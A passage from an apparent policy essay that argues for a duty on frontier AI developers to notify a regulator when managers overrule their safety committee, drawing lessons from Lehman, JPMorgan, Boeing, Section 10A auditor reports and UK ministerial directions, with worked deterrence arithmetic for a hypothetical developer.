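Even if a statute gives a committee member 30 days' notice, Northgate could dismiss her without it, and a court may decide that a month's pay is enough compensation. That would not protect the public, because Northgate may release the model in that month with nobody left to object. A better rule would treat her as still in office until the notice period ended and treat any approval the committee gave without her as invalid, so that Northgate would gain no time by dismissing her unlawfully.

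The rule would also have to cover suspension. At a hearing in March 2025, Reyes pointed out that the president could put reinstated inspectors general on leave immediately and dismiss them a month later. A committee member on paid leave keeps her title but cannot read the test results. Bahrain's rule for control staff already makes suspension reportable, and an AI statute should do the same.

### What a safety committee needs most

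Board approval for removing a chief risk officer is the most common feature of the bank rules, but it would be the least useful one for AI. It helps when a chief executive wants to remove an objector without the directors' knowledge. If the directors agree with the chief executive, it fails, as would a duty to report only to the board, because both rely on the directors to step in.

Public disclosure of a committee member's departure is harder for a company to control and, unlike publishing a safety finding, does not risk showing anyone how to defeat a filter. Journalists and investors can also notice a pattern, such as three departures in a year. But companies tend to announce departures in bland terms, and the announcement may come after the release.

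Notice to the authority matters most, provided that it arrives before the removal takes effect and includes reasons from both sides. The authority can then question the member about her work while she still has her files. India's draft offers a precedent for the timing. It requires a bank to give at least five working days' warning before a head of compliance or internal audit leaves early, although the bank may report a chief risk officer's departure afterwards. The failures at Silicon Valley Bank and HBOS show that the authority must also act on the information, so advance notice is a minimum protection.

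Companies will object that they sometimes need to act at once. If a member leaks a model's weights, Northgate should not have to wait a week to suspend her access. It could do so immediately and notify the authority the same day, as long as her recorded objections stayed in force and no replacement could withdraw them during the notice period.

A rule about people would still leave the committee itself exposed. Northgate could keep all five members and remove their power in other ways:

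- **Dissolution.** It could abolish the committee and hand its work to the product team. Later releases would then face no committee objection that anyone could override.
- **Budget cuts.** It could reduce the testing staff from twenty to four. The committee would object less often because it would find less.
- **A narrower mandate.** It could limit the committee to public releases, so that nobody reviewed a model's use inside the company.

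The bank rules deal with only some of this. The Basel guidelines and Bahrain's rulebook give directors control of the chief risk officer's budget, but their removal clauses do not require a bank to tell its supervisor about a budget cut. California has a right to advance notice of material changes to the authority of OpenAI's committee. That right would probably cover dissolving the committee or narrowing its mandate, but it might not cover a budget cut, which can leave the committee's written powers unchanged.

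A statute should therefore require advance notice of any change that removes a member, abolishes the committee or takes a class of decisions away from it. Budgets need a looser test because companies adjust them constantly. The statute could copy the British insurance rule and require notice of a cut when the committee asks for it. The chair is the person most likely to know whether losing sixteen testers means the filter will go untested, and she may find it easier to make a request about money than to accuse the chief executive of ignoring a danger.

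## Acting on a notice: what regulators did when they were told

Suppose Northgate's notice reaches the authority on Friday 29 May, three days before the release. It will make no difference unless somebody there has the job of reading it that day. That person must know enough about filters and attack tests to tell a serious objection from an overcautious one. They also need time to ask questions before Monday, and the legal power to act if the answers are poor.

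In two well-documented banking cases, a firm's own reports showed that it was breaking its risk limits, and its regulator did almost nothing.

### Lehman Brothers and the SEC

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Anton Valukas, the examiner in the bankruptcy case, investigated the causes with a team that interviewed more than 250 people. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told Congress what the SEC had known before the collapse.

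Lehman calculated every day how much it could expect to lose on its investments and compared the figure with a firm-wide limit. It assured the SEC in writing that this limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In May 2007 it committed to its largest investment, in the property company Archstone, although the deal would clearly take it over the limit. Managers then raised the limit. Lehman exceeded the new limit for much of the second half of 2007, and got back under it at the end of the year only by raising it again. Valukas described Archstone as the largest of several cases in which managers overruled or disregarded the firm's risk staff, much as managers did at Northgate.

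The SEC received Lehman's risk figures every month. In October 2007 its staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit the bank had recently raised. They asked whether Lehman's staff had properly reported the breaches to their superiors, but took no further action. The SEC also did nothing about some 30 deals that exceeded Lehman's separate limit on the size of a single deal.

It was fair to ask about internal reporting, since Lehman's directors had not known about the breach for several months in 2007 (The Economist, 2010). But senior managers had knowingly exceeded the limit because they expected the deals to make money, so the breach was more than the internal communication problem that the question implied.

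The SEC's main explanation was that it lacked the power to do more. Christopher Cox, its chairman at the time, told Valukas that the agency's legal authority covered only Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. The parent company had joined a voluntary SEC programme, which spared it supervision by the European Union. Valukas rejected this defence. The programme's rules let the SEC impose extra conditions on a firm that broke its undertakings, and Cox had told the Senate in February 2008 that the SEC could act quickly on signs of weakness.

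Cox had a point, though, because no agency had statutory authority over large investment bank holding companies. Valukas acknowledged this in a passage of the full examiner's report that Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) reproduced. Mary Schapiro, who succeeded Cox, called the programme "flawed in its design" and "never adequately staffed", but also said the SEC could have pushed the limits of its authority further, according to Courthouse News Service. Officials who doubt their powers will hesitate to use them, especially against a company with good lawyers. An AI statute should therefore list what the authority may do when it receives a notice.

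The SEC may also have lacked the skill to judge what it read. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Valukas that the SEC approached its work as a lawyer enforcing rules rather than a banker weighing risks. The Federal Reserve had the banking expertise but no authority over Lehman. In June 2008 the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit at Citibank as ready cash, although Lehman could not withdraw the money without disrupting its business. By August the Federal Reserve Bank of New York knew that Lehman was doing the same with nearly all of $5 billion it had pledged to JPMorgan. Neither agency told the other when it found out. Whichever office receives AI notices will need permission to show them to specialists elsewhere in government.

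Both agencies had also placed staff inside Lehman in March 2008, after a similar bank, Bear Stearns, nearly failed. Lehman then failed several stress tests in May and June, but neither agency ordered it to correct anything. The outside assessors that OpenAI has agreed to admit could likewise see a danger from inside the company without having the power to stop it.

Valukas argued that earlier action would have given the government more chances to soften Lehman's collapse, but he thought it "far from clear" that any regulator could have saved the firm.

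### The London Whale

JPMorgan's regulator, the OCC, had much clearer powers because it can order national banks to change how they operate. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012, its traders, including one nicknamed the London Whale, built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on these positions.

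In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the office had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. After a series of breaches in January, the bank adopted a new formula that cut one measure of the office's risk by about half. Like Lehman's decision to raise its limit, this ended the breach without removing the danger. JPMorgan included the breaches in reports to the OCC, but the examiners did not pursue them at the time.

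Relations between the bank and its examiners were poor. Treasury & Risk (2013) reported from the subcommittee's findings that JPMorgan had at one point limited the data it gave the OCC, citing a data breach. When chief executive Jamie Dimon learned that his finance chief had agreed to resume the reports, he reportedly raised his voice in anger. An OCC examiner recalled executives yelling at his colleagues and calling them "stupid".

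This may explain why the OCC did not have all the data it wanted, but it does not explain why examiners ignored breaches that the bank did report. They may have ignored them because there were so many. The bank had about four breaches every working day, so an examiner could learn very little from any one of them, and the subcommittee found that JPMorgan's own staff routinely disregarded them too. An override notice should therefore reach the authority as a separate document that somebody has to answer, because an override listed in a monthly table would be easy to miss.

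The authority should also find out whether a company has changed its safety thresholds. Northgate could decide in May to allow a filter to fail one time in eight, and the committee would then have no grounds to object to one that fails one time in ten. If a company changes a threshold against the committee's advice, the statute should treat the change itself as an override.

### Reporting pressure at Boeing

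The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on Boeing employees to carry out certain inspections and certify aircraft on its behalf, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). These employees, known as ODA unit members, exercise the government's authority. They therefore start from a stronger position than a safety committee, whose power usually comes from the company.

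She still has a boss who wants to deliver aeroplanes. In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work, and a supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty. Under § 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, interference can take two forms:

- Blatant or egregious behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to improperly influence the member's work.
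- Other duties or activities that conflict with her work for the FAA.

A unit member must promptly report interference to an office her company has designated. That office must investigate and tell the FAA about any instance she reported, what it found, and what the company did in response. The company may add mitigating factors. Congress let the FAA set the deadline and form of the report.

This law covers pressure that an override notice would miss. If Northgate's chief executive bullies the committee into approving the release, there is no override and no notice is due. Under a rule like § 44742, a member would have to report the bullying whether or not the committee gave in. But the definition covers only blatant or egregious behavior, so it probably excludes a chief executive who calmly mentions that a delay would make the next funding round fail.

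The reporting route is also weaker than the one for auditors. The company investigates before the FAA hears anything, and the section does not require the unit member to write to the FAA herself if the company's office fails to. An AI statute could copy the duty to report pressure but let the member report to the company and the authority at the same time.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA also cited hundreds of quality violations at two factories and said Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Some of the violations related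 to the January 2024 flight on which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off.

Boeing had 30 days to respond. The next day, it said it was reviewing the penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). Neither side appears to have announced a final outcome, so the allegation about the unit member remains unproven.

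The FAA had the expertise and legal power that the SEC seemed to lack at Lehman, and it used the largest penalty the law allowed. But it proposed the fines at least 18 months after the events, which is too late to count as early warning. The FAA did not explain in its announcement how it learned of the pressure or mention § 44742, so the case is not evidence that the reporting duty works. The FAA had also acted on similar allegations before § 44742 existed. In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over claims that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on people doing the FAA's work at a plant in South Carolina.

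Skilled regulators can also miss problems. US accident investigators concluded in June 2025 that ineffective FAA inspections and audits had contributed to the panel blowout, according to Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues*. A duty to report pressure is most useful when inspectors can check the aircraft or the AI model themselves.

### When penalties for silence produce too many reports

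A regulator that fears missing something may decide to punish silence heavily. The economist Előd Takáts showed how this can backfire. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled the reports that banks must send the government about customers who may be laundering money. The argument runs as follows:

1. A bank checks a transfer, but the check is imperfect, so even a transfer that looks innocent has some probability *q* of being criminal.
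2. The bank pays a fine *F* if it stays silent and the government later proves laundering. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, apart from the cost *c* of preparing the report.
3. If the government investigates an unreported transfer with probability *I*, staying silent about an innocent-looking one costs the bank *q* × *I* × *F* on average.
4. When the fine is so high that this exceeds *c*, the bank reports transfers it believes are innocent.
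5. If the bank reports everything, its reports no longer help the government decide what to investigate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are criminal and the bank's check is right 80% of the time. It flags 80 of the criminal transfers but also 180 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only those 260, about 31% of its reports concern laundering. Of the other 740 transfers, 20 are criminal, or 2.7%. Suppose also that a report costs $100 to prepare and the government investigates 5% of unreported transfers. If the fine for not reporting a criminal transfer is above $74,000, it is cheaper for the bank to report the other 740 as well. The government then receives 1,000 reports, of which only 10% concern laundering.

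In the model, the government investigates a transfer in proportion to the chance that it is criminal. With these numbers, when the bank is selective, the government would investigate 57% of the reports and catch about 47 launderers per 1,000 transfers. When the bank reports everything, the government would investigate less than 19% of the reports and catch fewer than 19 launderers per 1,000 transfers.

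A very low fine doesn't work either, because the bank then saves money by not checking its customers at all. Takáts therefore recommended moderate fines, a temporary guarantee that banks with good reporting records would not be fined, and a fee for each report so that banks would think before filing.

His evidence from the United States fits the theory but does not prove it. Fines for failing to report rose steeply after 2002. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as staff being moved to terrorism cases after the September 2001 attacks.

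A later study from Italy had more encouraging results. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that supervisors had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks they had not. Inspected banks later filed about 18% more reports. Reports that the Italian authority rated as important rose about as much as the rest, which suggests that the extra reports were not mostly worthless.

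The increase came mainly from inspections that led to a reprimand or a penalty, while inspections without consequences had no clear effect. The researchers matched banks on size, location and past reporting, but supervisors did not choose banks at random, so some of the difference may still reflect which banks they inspected. The two studies are compatible, because Takáts expected moderate pressure to improve reporting and only excessive pressure to ruin it.

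This problem is less likely to affect override notices than bank reports. A bank has to guess whether a customer is a criminal, but Northgate knows whether its chief executive overruled the committee. The notice also includes the committee's full finding, while Takáts assumed that a bank could not convey everything it knew in a short report. A heavy fine for hiding an override should therefore not lead the company to file too many notices.

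The danger arises earlier, when the committee decides whether to object. If members could be punished for approving a model that later caused harm, they would have good reason to object to every release. Management would overrule them each time, and the authority would receive a notice for every model, with no way to tell which were serious. This is another reason to penalise members only for withholding a recorded objection, not for an honest judgment that proves wrong. Takáts's reporting fee would be a mistake here because it would give managers another reason to talk the committee out of objecting.

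### What the authority can do with a notice

The authority's response to one notice will affect how the company and its committee behave before the next. It has five main options.

Asking questions is the easiest response. The authority could ask Northgate why the chief executive thinks the model adds little risk, and what the company will do if someone gets past the filter. It should put the same questions separately to the committee's chair. Managers who expect such questions have a reason to work out their answers before they overrule the committee, and committee members can see that someone reads their findings. If the authority asked only about procedure, as the SEC did at Lehman, the company would mostly learn to keep tidy records.

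An inspection lets the authority test the filter itself and interview the people who found the fault. The Italian results suggest that the authority should be ready to issue a reprimand if it finds something wrong. It must also inspect companies that have filed no notices. If it visits only companies that report an override, a manager can avoid a visit by pressing the committee to approve. Visiting the others might also uncover hidden overrides.

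A temporary hold is the only option that reliably prevents harm from the release, and the one companies will try hardest to avoid. If the authority stopped every release that a committee opposed, the committee would in effect have a veto, and the chief executive would focus on changing its vote or its members. The authority should probably save holds for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, and for notices that leave out the committee's finding. Limiting each hold to a short period, perhaps ten days, would keep filing bearable for a company with a good case.

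Publication warns people who could be hurt. Valukas criticised the SEC for not making Lehman disclose that it was ignoring its limits, while investors traded billions of its shares on misleading information. But publication also carries the risks to security and candour already described, and news of a committee's objection could damage a company that was right to overrule it. The authority could publish annually the number of notices from each company, and release the findings once the company has fixed the fault.

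The authority will often be right to take no action, because some committees will be too cautious. But if it doesn't reply, the company can't tell whether it considered the notice or never read it. If Northgate hears nothing and the model later causes harm, the company will argue that the authority knew about the objection and accepted the release. The authority should therefore reply to every notice, if only to confirm that an official has read it and that the lack of action is not approval. It should send the same reply to the committee's chair, who may otherwise decide after two or three unanswered notices that recording an objection isn't worth the trouble it causes her.

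## Judging whether notice deters overrides or only records them

An override notice makes the authority more likely to learn that Northgate's chief executive overruled the safety committee. That matters to him only if the authority might then do something he wants to avoid. Notice doesn't change what Northgate gains by releasing its model early, so whether it deters him depends on a simple comparison between that gain and the risk of such a response.

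### The arithmetic of an override

If Northgate's managers think only about money, they will overrule the committee when

*G* > *p* × *a* × *C*

*G* is what the company gains from the override, *p* is the chance that the regulator learns of it, *a* is the chance that the regulator acts once it knows, and *C* is the cost to the company if the regulator acts. The right-hand side is the expected cost of the override.

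The figures in this example are invented. Releasing the model on 1 June instead of three weeks later is worth $200 million to Northgate, because a rival is about to launch something similar. Without a notice duty, the authority has only a 5% chance of finding out about the override, perhaps through a leak, and a 20% chance of acting if it does. Action would cost Northgate $500 million in penalties and lost sales, so the expected cost of the override is 0.05 × 0.20 × $500 million, or $5 million.

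A notice duty raises the chance that the regulator finds out to 95%. It isn't 100% because Northgate might illegally stay silent. The expected cost rises to $95 million, 19 times what it was before but still less than half of Northgate's gain. Northgate files its notice and releases the model, so the duty records the override but doesn't deter it.

The authority would deter this override only if its chance of acting exceeded $200 million ÷ (0.95 × $500 million), or about 42%. Perfect reporting would lower that figure only to 40%. Once most overrides reach the authority, legislators can deter more overrides by giving it staff and powers than by tightening the filing rules. At Lehman and JPMorgan, regulators received the figures and did almost nothing, so *p* was close to 100% and *a* was close to zero.

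The duty would still deter some smaller overrides. If three weeks' delay would cost Northgate only $60 million, an expected cost of $95 million from overriding is enough to make it wait. At a 20% chance of action, the duty deters every override worth between $5 million and $95 million, but not those worth more. The more valuable overrides may include some of the riskiest, since a model's most valuable new abilities can also be its most dangerous.

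The authority shouldn't treat every notice alike, because managers are sometimes right to overrule a committee. Suppose it acts on 60% of overrides that involve a serious danger and 4% of those where the committee was too cautious. Northgate's expected cost is then $285 million for the first kind of override and $19 million for the second. It would drop the first kind and go ahead with the second, which is roughly what the public would want. This works only if the authority can tell the two apart and Northgate expects it to.

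### When the committee gives way first

Another option for Northgate is an anticipatory concession, in which a committee softens its finding so that management has nothing to override and the company has no notice to file.

Suppose the chief executive sees a draft recommending a three-week wait. He sends his head of product to talk to the committee members, who know he will probably release the model whatever they write. She offers a one-day patch and monthly monitoring. The members change "wait three weeks" to "acceptable with monitoring", although the filter still fails in nearly one attempt in ten. The delay and the patch cost Northgate $20 million.

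The table compares what Northgate can expect to gain from each choice, after subtracting the costs.

| Northgate's choice | No notice duty | Notice duty, 20% chance of action | Notice duty, 50% chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule the committee | $195 million | $105 million | A loss of $37.5 million |
| Win a concession | $180 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| Wait three weeks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

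A notice duty changes the most profitable choice from overruling the committee to the concession. A tougher authority deters the override but not the release, and no notice arrives in either case. The public may even be worse off than before the duty existed, because Northgate's files now contain an approval instead of an honest objection that an investigator could have found after an accident.

The authority can make concessions less attractive by looking for them. If it had a 10% chance of discovering that managers had pressed the committee to change its finding, and a $1 billion penalty always followed, the concession would cost Northgate another $100 million on average. It would then be worth $80 million, less than the $105 million from overruling the committee and filing a notice. But if the authority also had a 50% chance of acting on notices, Northgate would seek a concession again.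 It would do best to wait only if the chance of discovery rose above 18%.

The committee can also use the $95 million. Suppose it offers to approve the release if Northgate spends nine days improving the filter until it fails in only one attempt in 100, at a cost of $60 million. Without a notice duty, Northgate would refuse, because overruling the committee costs only $5 million. With the duty, accepting the offer is cheaper than an override, so Northgate accepts. The model becomes safer, and the company again files no notice.

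The SEC believes Section 10A gives auditors this leverage. The duty to notify gives management more to lose from an override, which may lead it to fix the filter or to pressure the committee. Members who can't easily lose their jobs are better placed to keep insisting on the filter.

### Lohmann's central banker

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) analyses a similar bargain. In its model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing the banker, at a cost to itself. When a shock is extreme, the threat of dismissal forces the banker to accommodate it.

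As a simplified example, suppose that dismissing the banker would be as bad for the government as inflation three percentage points away from the rate it wants. In an ordinary year the government wants 4% and the banker wants 2%. The gap is only two points, so she can safely choose 2%. After a severe shock the government wants 8%. It would dismiss her for choosing 2%, so she chooses 5%, the lowest rate that lets her keep her job.

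The government dismisses nobody in either year, so a count of dismissals would be zero for both, even though the banker got her way in the first year and gave up three points in the second.

The example also supports the case for leverage. If dismissing the banker were as bad for the government as a five-point gap, she could choose 3% after the shock and still keep her job. An adviser who expects to be overruled has to concede less when overruling her would hurt the other side more. By that reasoning, a notice duty should strengthen a safety committee as long as the committee is bargaining over what the company does.

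Two differences make the comparison less reassuring. In Lohmann's model, it is useful for the banker to give way in extreme conditions because a rigid policy would then do the most damage. A safety committee is under the most pressure when a release is worth the most to the company, and giving way then may be unwise. Outsiders can also see the banker's concession in the inflation rate, but if Northgate's committee changes its description of the danger and the filter stays the same, they see only a favourable finding.

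### Lawsuits and a clear conscience

The formula leaves out what could happen in court. If a thief uses Northgate's model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would want to prove that management knew about the faulty filter. The committee's finding might come out in the lawsuit anyway, but a notice would be dated proof that the company had read the finding and rejected it. Keeping the authority's copy confidential might not stop a court from ordering Northgate to hand over its own copy.

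This could add a lot to the cost of a dangerous release. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an attack, the hospital would sue for $1 billion, and the notice would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 60%. The notice would then add $30 million to Northgate's expected costs, bringing them to $125 million. If the chance of an attack were 40%, it would add $120 million, and the total of $215 million would be enough to deter the override.

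The threat of a lawsuit deters overrides most where the danger is greatest, even if the authority is slow or timid. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to press for a softer finding before anyone signs it.

Disclosure might also make an override feel more acceptable. A chief executive who would hesitate to overrule the committee in secret may feel that he has done his duty once he tells the authority. If the authority doesn't object, he may feel that it shares the responsibility. Committee members could likewise argue less forcefully with management because they expect an official to read their objection.

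The size of this effect is hard to guess, and there seems to be no direct evidence from notices of this kind. If the effect exists, a notice duty could increase the number of overrides, especially where *a* is so low that the company has little else to worry about.

### Section 10A's small numbers

Section 10A, which covers auditors and illegal acts, has the longest record of the comparable rules. The SEC received six reports in the first four years, up to 14 December 1999, and another 23 by 15 May 2003, according to GAO. In its 2025 statement, the SEC put the average at about five a year over 29 years, which implies roughly 145 reports.

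The SEC receives so few of these reports that it let its approval to collect them lapse in June 2021. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, but not for fewer than ten reports a year. The SEC soon asked for a new approval in case the number rose.

By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against eight of the 29 companies named in the reports. It was still investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. Excluding the open investigations, the SEC took formal action in eight of 19 cases, or 42%, which happens to match the rate needed to deter Northgate.

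Some of the other 11 companies also faced consequences. GAO found that some fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction after discussions, for example by getting an outside review of their quarterly accounts. The SEC might close other cases because the company had few assets or had gone out of business.

Regulators have responded much better to Section 10A reports than they did to warnings at Lehman or JPMorgan. An AI authority would probably act on override notices less often, because Section 10A reports concern likely breaches of law and most overrides would be legal.

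### Where were the missing reports?

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's main professional body, attributed the low numbers to early correction. It told GAO that companies usually act in time when an auditor reports an illegal act to them, often with help from lawyers, so the auditor has nothing to send to the SEC. If the AICPA is right, the duty works mostly through private conversations, and a low count is a sign of success.

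SEC officials agreed that this was one reason but thought there were others, including that some auditors decided no report was required. The AICPA rejected the SEC's other explanations, according to GAO's earlier review of February 2000. However, the AICPA had not specifically studied Section 10A reporting, so its explanation rested on its representatives' judgment.

By then the SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have been required to file a report. It concluded that four involved no apparent illegal act that required one, and the other three became active enforcement cases. If all three auditors should have reported, the SEC had received only six of the nine reports due in the cases it knew about. The true share of missing reports could have been higher, because the SEC could count only the cases it had noticed.

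John Dingell, the Democratic congressman who had asked GAO for the figures, called them "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003) and asked the SEC, "where are all the missing 10A reports?" He pointed out that the SEC had handled about 600 enforcement cases in its last fiscal year and that 23% of them involved accounting or auditing. That is about 138 cases in one year, compared with 29 reports in more than seven years.

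Dingell's comparison is rough, because an auditor can't report a fraud it never discovered, and many accounting violations don't meet Section 10A's strict test. But the AICPA's explanation doesn't fit these cases well either. If a company had corrected the problem as soon as its auditor mentioned it, the SEC would often have had less reason to pursue the company. In many of the 138 cases, the auditor probably either missed the problem or knew about it and kept quiet.

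Companies and auditors also filed more reports after 1999, rising from about 1.5 a year to nearly seven a year until May 2003. The SEC brought its first cases against auditors who had failed to report in October 2000, and those cases may have persuaded others to file. But Enron and several other companies collapsed in accounting scandals during those years, so auditors may have found more to report.

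These figures do not include cases in which an auditor gave in. BDO's withdrawn demand for an investigation was not counted, and BDO's clean audit opinion looked the same as one from an auditor that had persuaded its client to fix a problem.

### Ministers who overrule their officials

The British government has a rule that puts some overrides on the public record. The permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, answers directly to Parliament for the department's spending. She can formally object to a minister's plan if she thinks the spending is unauthorised, improper, wasteful or unworkable. Freeguard's *Sense of direction* lists these four grounds as regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility.

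She first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, she should ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Since 2011 there has been a presumption in favour of publishing each direction unless the matter must stay confidential, according to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*.

These orders resemble override notices more than Section 10A reports do. The minister is entitled to overrule the official, just as Northgate's chief executive may be entitled to overrule his committee. The official also has a good reason to ask for the order, because it lets her show Parliament who made the decision.

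The government published no directions between 2011 and 2014. It averaged fewer than three a year over the decade before 2020, according to Durrant (2021), writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank. He thought ministers normally look for another option when officials warn them about a policy. The AICPA gives the same explanation, and it is plausible here because a minister has to sign what is in effect a statement that she rejected expert advice.

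But the published figures can't confirm deterrence. When a member of Parliament asked how many directions officials had requested over ten years, HM Treasury replied that 41 had been published since April 2011. If a permanent secretary asked for a direction and the minister then dropped the plan, that would be strong evidence of deterrence, but it would not appear among the 41. The figure also leaves out cases in which a permanent secretary had doubts but decided not to ask.

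The public count may also miss some directions that ministers issued, so a count of zero doesn't mean that no minister overruled an official. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* reproduces a November 2024 answer in which the government said it had published no directions since 6 July. When a direction is confidential, the official instead informs the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains the need for secrecy and says when she expects it to end. When another member asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray answered for the Treasury that it does not publish that information (Murray 2026, in *Ministerial Powers*).

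In 2020 the number jumped to 19. The pandemic had made speed far more valuable, so *G* in the formula rose. Ministers may also have had less to lose by overruling an official. Parliament used to examine each direction closely, but Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reported the institute's view that each one now attracted less attention. The institute saw both the increase and that year's many policy U-turns as signs of a government acting at speed. The increase doesn't show that ministers had lost respect for advice.

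An AI authority could have the same problem with attention. Suppose its staff can act on five notices a year. If ten arrive, it can act on half, and Northgate's expected cost is $237.5 million, enough to deter the release. If 20 arrive, it can act on only a quarter, and the expected cost falls to about $119 million. More companies would then find an override worthwhile, and the staff could act on an even smaller share of notices. A race between developers could start this cycle, because each would gain more from releasing early.

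### South Africa's hundreds of reports

South African auditors file far more reports than American ones. South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA, 2025) received 109 first reports of "reportable irregularities" between January and March 2025. At that rate it would receive about 436 in a year, nearly 90 times the American average, although one quarter may not be typical.

Part of the difference is timing. An American auditor reports only after the company has had a chance to fix the problem and failed. A South African auditor reports to the regulator first, then reports again on whether the irregularity is continuing, has stopped or never existed. South African reports also cover a broader range of subjects, and the most common breaches involved company law, income tax, pensions and unemployment insurance.

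The IRBA received 108 second reports for the same quarter. In 75 cases the irregularity was continuing, in 27 it had stopped, and in six it had never existed. The IRBA forwarded the continuing cases to the authorities responsible for them.

Under Section 10A, the 27 companies that stopped might never have appeared in the figures, because the SEC doesn't hear about problems that a company fixes in time. The South African system counts them and also reveals false alarms, which make up fewer than 6% of second reports and don't seem to be overwhelming the regulator.

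Only a quarter of the South African irregularities had stopped by the second report, which casts some doubt on the AICPA's claim that most companies act promptly when an auditor raises a problem. The comparison isn't a fair test, since the two countries' auditors report different kinds of breaches and a company may need longer to settle a tax problem than to correct its accounts. The 27 cases don't prove that reporting works, either, because some of those companies might have stopped anyway.

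An AI statute could adopt the second report. Thirty days after an override, Northgate could tell the authority whether it was still using the model with the faulty filter. The authority would then know how often companies fixed a fault after filing a notice, as well as how often they overruled their committees.

### What could separate deterrence from concession

If an AI authority receives no notices in its first year, managers may have accepted every serious objection, or no serious dispute may have arisen. Committees may also have softened their findings, or companies may have bypassed their committees or hidden overrides. Attorney General Barr's letter about the Mueller investigation was similarly ambiguous.

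There are so few frontier developers that chance makes the count even harder to interpret. Suppose they would together overrule an average of two serious objections a year without a notice duty, and one with it. If overrides happen independently and at random, the chance of a year with none is 37% when the duty works and 14% when it has no effect. A single year without overrides is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, even if every company reports honestly.

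The authority would learn more from the underlying records than from the count. In the table below, "evasion" means bypassing the committee or failing to file a notice.

| Evidence | If notice deters overrides | If committees give way | If companies evade the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the committee's findings | Serious objections remain until the company fixes the fault | Objections disappear without new test results | Some releases have no finding at all |
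| Release dates | Models wait after an objection | Models go out close to schedule | Models go out before the review ends or despite an objection |
| Independent tests of released models | Serious faults become rarer | Faults remain that the committee called acceptable | Faults turn up in models that the committee never cleared |
| Confidential interviews with members | Managers changed their plans | Members changed their findings under pressure | Members learned of releases afterwards |

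Test results are especially useful because they don't depend on whether committee members are willing to object. Suppose that before the duty began, Northgate's committee objected to eight out of ten models whose filters failed more than 5% of the time. A year later, it objects to three out of ten models with similar filters. Unless the members can point to new evidence that such failures matter less, they have probably lowered their standards. If instead they still object to eight out of ten and Northgate repairs all eight, the duty looks more like a success.

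A third and even better result would be for Northgate's engineers to start fixing filters before the committee saw them, so that only two models all year had such a high failure rate. The committee would then object less often without having become weaker, but counting objections alone would make it look as if the committee were giving in.

The same records could help an inspector find objections that members never wrote down because they expected to lose. If the testers reported that a filter failed one time in ten and the committee's first draft didn't mention it, the inspector could ask why. Interviews would help too, especially with members who have left and no longer depend on the company. But people may remember their own conduct as better than it was, and a committee that has worked with the same chief executive for years may no longer notice what it leaves out.

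The authority would also need to choose some models at random and test them itself. If it tested only models that had already caused concern, it couldn't tell whether faults were becoming less common across the industry.

Comparing companies would be difficult because there are too few frontier developers, and their models differ too much, to match similar ones as researchers did with Italian banks. Legislators could apply the duty to some developers a year before the others, but a single unusual release could distort the result.

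The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the companies knows how often managers overrule safety committees now. Without that baseline, nobody could tell whether a notice duty had reduced the number. A statute could require developers to keep an internal register of objections and overrides for a year before the first notices are due, and to give it to the authority when the duty begins. Managers would know that the authority would read the register, so they might overrule committees less often than usual that year, and a comparison with later years would then understate the duty's effect.

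## Drafting a notice duty for a frontier AI developer

If Northgate released its model against its safety committee's advice, existing laws would require it to disclose a good deal about the model, but none appears to require it to disclose that advice.

### What current law would reveal

California's SB 53, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and can be fined up to $1 million for violating the framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments before a release. But a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company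 can comply with a framework that gives its safety committee no power or doesn't mention one.

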